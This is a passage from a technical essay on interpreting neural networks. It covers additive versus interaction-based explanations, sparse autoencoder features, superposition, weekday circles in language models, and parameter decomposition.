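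SPEX needed between about 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the model for each text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that an important group of words usually contains smaller important groups, a pattern that boosted trees learn easily, so they train such trees on a modest number of masked versions of the text and read the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than LASSO, a sparse additive fit. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving while LASSO stopped, as one would expect if interactions caused LASSO's remaining error. About 200 terms were enough on the two tasks where they checked.

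People may still struggle to use the results, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than separate scores. Some interactions are easy to understand. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares interactions between spans of text with human annotations. Pairs based on attention weights scored 57.4 per cent for agreement, while pairs based on Shapley values scored 30.2 per cent, below the 33.8 per cent for random pairs. An explanation can disagree with annotators and still be faithful to the model, since a model may combine words in ways that no annotator would, but it is not much use if people cannot understand it.

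Cancellation can also hide interactions when additive scores are used to find them. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) examines pairs of tokens in eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One way to rank pairs is by the absolute value of the sum of their two tokens' scores. A pair with scores of +2 and −2 then ranks last, however strongly its tokens interact, so the paper also measures interaction directly.

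### Reporting the error of a sum

There is a good case for summarising even a non-additive model by a sum. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX needed on average 370 terms to reproduce the model almost perfectly, while an additive fit reached an R² of 0.84 with one number per word. A dozen numbers and a statement of how wrong they can be would serve most readers better than 370 terms. Rudin's objection that an imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere is still valid, but it matters less if the user knows roughly where and by how much.

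The error depends on how one changes the input, so a single figure for "faithfulness" is incomplete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful, for a stated family of changes and a stated tolerance, if they predict the effects of those changes within that tolerance and the model's training prepared it for such changes. Randomly masking half the words of a review may well fail the second condition, which is a reason for caution about the R² figures above.

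The method of removal also matters. *ICE* (2026) tests explanations both by deleting tokens and by filling the gaps with retrieved text. In Hindi, switching from deletion to infill raised the faithfulness score for GPT-2 from 65.4 to 68.8 per cent, but lowered the score for Llama 3.1 to 35.1 per cent, which the paper classes as anti-faithful. An analyst who used only deletion could have reached the opposite conclusion about Llama.

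A usable report of an additive explanation would therefore contain:

- the reference point, such as the average customer or an empty text, and the way of treating missing features;
- the changes tested, for example masking one to five words;
- the typical and the largest error, in the units of the output, since R² can hide rare but serious mistakes;
- for each feature, the spread over orders or the size of its interactions.

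For the film review, the report might read as follows, with invented figures: "In each of 1,000 trials, we masked one to five words at random. The sum predicted the change in log-odds to within 0.3 in 95 per cent of trials. The largest error was 1.4, when we masked 'never' but kept 'fails'." Anyone who can run the model can easily produce real figures.

Such a report also helps the reader decide when not to use the sum. If a customer asks what their score would be with a higher income and the same debt, the bank can run the model on the changed application and give the exact answer, so it does not need Shapley values.

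## Applying the criterion inside a neural network

A sum over single words cannot capture "never fails", because the effect of each word depends on the other. A pixel's effect also depends on the pixels around it, since the same grey dot can be part of a face or a road. An additive account of a language or image model therefore needs variables other than single words or pixels. These variables must also be meaningful, because any function can be made additive with a suitable choice of variables. Many researchers look for them in the network's *activations*, the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

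### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls activations *decomposable* if they can be described by features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network has detected, such as a left-facing curve or a dog's snout, rather than a column in a table. Lipton's decomposability also requires understandable parts, but their meanings need not be independent.

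This definition concerns a network's intermediate state, while additive separability concerns how the output depends on the inputs. A network could have perfectly readable features and still combine them in a complicated way.

Elhage and colleagues also hypothesize that activations are usually *linear*, which means that each feature has its own direction:

h = x1·W1 + x2·W2 + ...

Here h is the activation, xi is the strength of feature i, and Wi is its direction, a list of numbers as long as h. Only the step from features to activation is a sum, since the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

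Neurons, the individual entries of an activation, would be convenient features, but many respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the directions representing the five features formed a pentagon.

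Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Measuring the activation along each of the five directions gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Filtering these readings by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the rest, which is a usable reading. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1. Each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the filter removes, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and passes. Only feature 2 remains after filtering, even though it is inactive and the activation is still an exact sum. Such errors are tolerable only if features are rarely active together.

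*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore distinguishes features that a linear readout can recover to a set accuracy from features that need a nonlinear readout, like the filter in this example.

### An additive activation with a non-additive output

Later layers turn the activation into an output. If they only take a weighted sum of its entries, with weights r, then

r·h = x1·(r·W1) + x2·(r·W2) + ...

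Each feature makes a separate contribution to the score, whatever the angles between the directions. Real networks do more than this. Suppose a network detects praise (x1) and exclamation marks (x2) in a film review, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and computes an enthusiasm score with weights 2 and 1. The table compares this linear readout with two common alternatives. One is a ReLU unit, max(0, 2·x1 + x2 − 2). The other divides the activation by its length before applying the same weights. (Networks add a tiny constant to the length, so an activation of zero stays zero.)

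| Praise | Exclamation marks | Linear readout | ReLU unit | Readout after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.12 |
| Mixed difference | | 0 | 1 | −0.88 |

After normalization, exclamation marks add 1 point to a review without praise but only 0.12 to a review with it. In the ReLU column, neither feature has any effect alone. Yet in every column the activation is the same sum of two directions and both features keep their meaning, so an additive representation does not make the computation additive.

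### Measuring how far the effects add up

Researchers usually find directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, with some error. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the features' effects on the output are also additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features in one layer, removed random subsets of them, kept the rest of the activation fixed, and ran the remainder of the model. They fitted an additive model to 256 of these trials and tested it on 128 others. They measured the share of variance that the additive model does not explain, which corresponds to the interaction share of a functional ANOVA with 16 binary variables.

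The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but many of the values were small. In the main comparison, which covered six tasks on each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the additive fit ranked the subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.996 but required 137 coefficients per prompt instead of 17.

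The choice of directions matters. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 SAE contributions with random rotations of them, which span the same space and have the same total, the additive fit was worse in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the share that the additive fit missed rose from 2 to 12 per cent. This is good evidence that SAEs find better variables than arbitrary axes through the same activations.

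Additivity failed when the researchers added features instead of removing them. They took 16 published *steering* directions, which people add to activations to change a model's behaviour, and tested 1,024 combinations on 1,400 exam questions. The additive fit left 64 per cent of the variance in the overall response unexplained, and including pairwise terms still left 39 per cent. Testing each direction separately would therefore give a poor idea of what several do together.

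Ma and colleagues fit a new sum for every prompt, so the low missed shares for removal show only that the selected features barely interact with each other on each prompt. A feature's effect can still change from one prompt to another, unlike a shape function in an additive model, which is the same for every input. Suppose two features contribute x1 + x2 to a sentiment score, but a negation elsewhere in the text changes this to −x1 − x2. The prompts with and without the negation would both get a perfect additivity score, even though the effect of each feature reverses between them.

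*PolySAE* (2026) changes the dictionary instead. Its decoder adds terms for pairs and triples of features, so the reconstruction includes interactions between them. One learned pair, "coffee" and "star", corresponds to texts about Starbucks, which neither feature represents alone. An ordinary SAE could handle this case by giving Starbucks its own direction, much as a feature for "man aged 18 to 20" made Rudin's arrest rules additive. This keeps the reconstruction additive, but it requires a new dictionary entry for every combination and hides how the combination relates to its parts.

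### Weekdays on a circle

A feature may also need more than one number to represent it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multidimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

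Seven weekdays spaced evenly around a circle fail both tests. If Monday is at angle 0, the horizontal coordinates of Tuesday and Sunday are both 0.62, so this coordinate alone can't identify the day. The coordinates aren't independent either, because knowing one leaves at most two possibilities for the other. Moving forward by some number of days means rotating the point by an angle b:

new x = x·cos(b) − y·sin(b)

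If the network also stores the number of days as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(b) and sin(b), this formula multiplies features together, so it cannot be written as a sum of one-variable terms.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping similar SAE directions and testing each group for both kinds of reducibility. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 30, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

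The researchers then used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In the activation for the starting day, the researchers moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle's two coordinates therefore carried nearly all the information about the starting day that the task required.

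The intervention was necessary because a model can have the circles and still be unable to answer the questions. GPT-2 has them but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, and guessing would get about 7. Engels and colleagues also say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples. Irreducible features may be rare, or their method may miss most of them.

### Seven spokes

Seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, can also describe the weekday circle. Only one is active at a time, so their sum reproduces all seven points exactly. However, the list of features omits how the days are arranged, for example that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. If points between the days also had a meaning, such as Monday evening, seven on-off features would miss that too.

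Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday in Mistral 7B, which hinted that the model places times of day between the weekdays on a circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and largely rejected it. In Llama 3.1 8B, times of day shifted a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

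When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Prompts that were ambiguous between two days produced activations on one day's spoke, closer to the centre, rather than between the two days. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that the words for weekdays partly cause the steps in the output, and that a concept with only seven values is likely to have separate states; colour might behave differently.

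Their results weaken the case for a continuous circle more than the case for two dimensions, since Engels and colleagues' definition does not require continuity. But another result that Gupta and colleagues cite is harder to reconcile with the rotation formula. Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate, and that Llama reasons about such concepts with base-10 addition. Finding a circle therefore does not show that the network computes by rotation.

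Gupta and colleagues also took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly moved the points for all seven days together. Removing this common shift reduced the scatter within each weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, which cut the variance by about seven eighths. In this plane, the activation is therefore approximately the sum of a context term and a day term.

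### Splitting the weights instead

A network's weights determine how it computes its activations, so some researchers try to split the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) did this for toy networks whose mechanisms were known, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used less memory by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices of the form u·vᵀ. Multiplying an activation by such a matrix gives the vector u, scaled by how much of direction v the activation contains.

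*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits the model's weights into parts that have to add up to the original weights, and as few parts as possible should matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the other parts, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. During training, an optimizer searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

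This last requirement rules out a trivial decomposition that has a separate set of weights for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. Such a decomposition would pass a test that removes all the other parts at once, but it wouldn't explain how the model works. It fails if the test leaves some of the other parts in place, because those parts interfere.

The result has about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 matter at each position in a text. Many have recognizable roles, and Bushnaq and colleagues could change the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single part. But with only the important parts running, the model was about as accurate as the original had been after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The parts are also not fully independent. When the researchers searched for a damaging combination of parts, the output changed moderately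 after 20 steps of search and became almost unrelated to the original after 320. They would like the result to be more robust, but doubt that it needs to be completely robust, because such combinations are unlikely to come up in practice.

Splitting weights has the same problem as splitting activations. The parts of a weight matrix sum exactly, and so do their contributions to the input of a ReLU or similar unit, but the unit's output is not the sum of what each part would produce alone. In the removal test, if the output stays the same whichever unimportant parts one removes, those parts don't interact on that input, but the 205 important ones may still interact in any way. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary measurement inside the network and found that most pairs interact weakly, while a few parts interact with nearly all the others. They call the measure crude, and it does not measure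 how much these interactions affect the output.

### How much independence to demand

As with additive models, the main argument for independent parts is that they make the description shorter. Describing 205 independent parts takes 205 numbers, but if the parts could interact in any combination, it would take one number for each subset, or more than 10^61. Elhage and colleagues consider decomposability the most important property of a representation because it lets people reason about a network without holding all of it in their heads. Bushnaq and colleagues add that nobody could decompose a network that had no distinct parts doing different things on different inputs.

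The opposing worry is that a method that can produce only one-dimensional additive parts will produce them even where none exist. The ReLU unit in the example outputs 1 when a review has both praise and exclamation marks, and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit gives each feature an effect of 0.5, although neither has any effect alone, and the fit is off by 0.25 in all four rows. Engels and colleagues similarly question whether single SAE features are the right units for understanding a computation if some features are multidimensional.

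Engels and colleagues dispute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, so these positions conflict less than they appear to. They still write the activation as a sum, but they describe each feature's strength with a small group of numbers instead of a single one. This resembles Chen and Ye's separability between groups of features. The sum can also include a short list of interactions between groups wherever someone has measured them.

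Groups need a size limit, however, because a single group containing the whole network would satisfy the definition and explain nothing. Engels and colleagues' test for reducibility sets a limit by keeping numbers together only if no rotation separates them. But they acknowledge that the test depends only on how activations are distributed, so researchers still have to intervene on the network to show that it uses the group as a unit.
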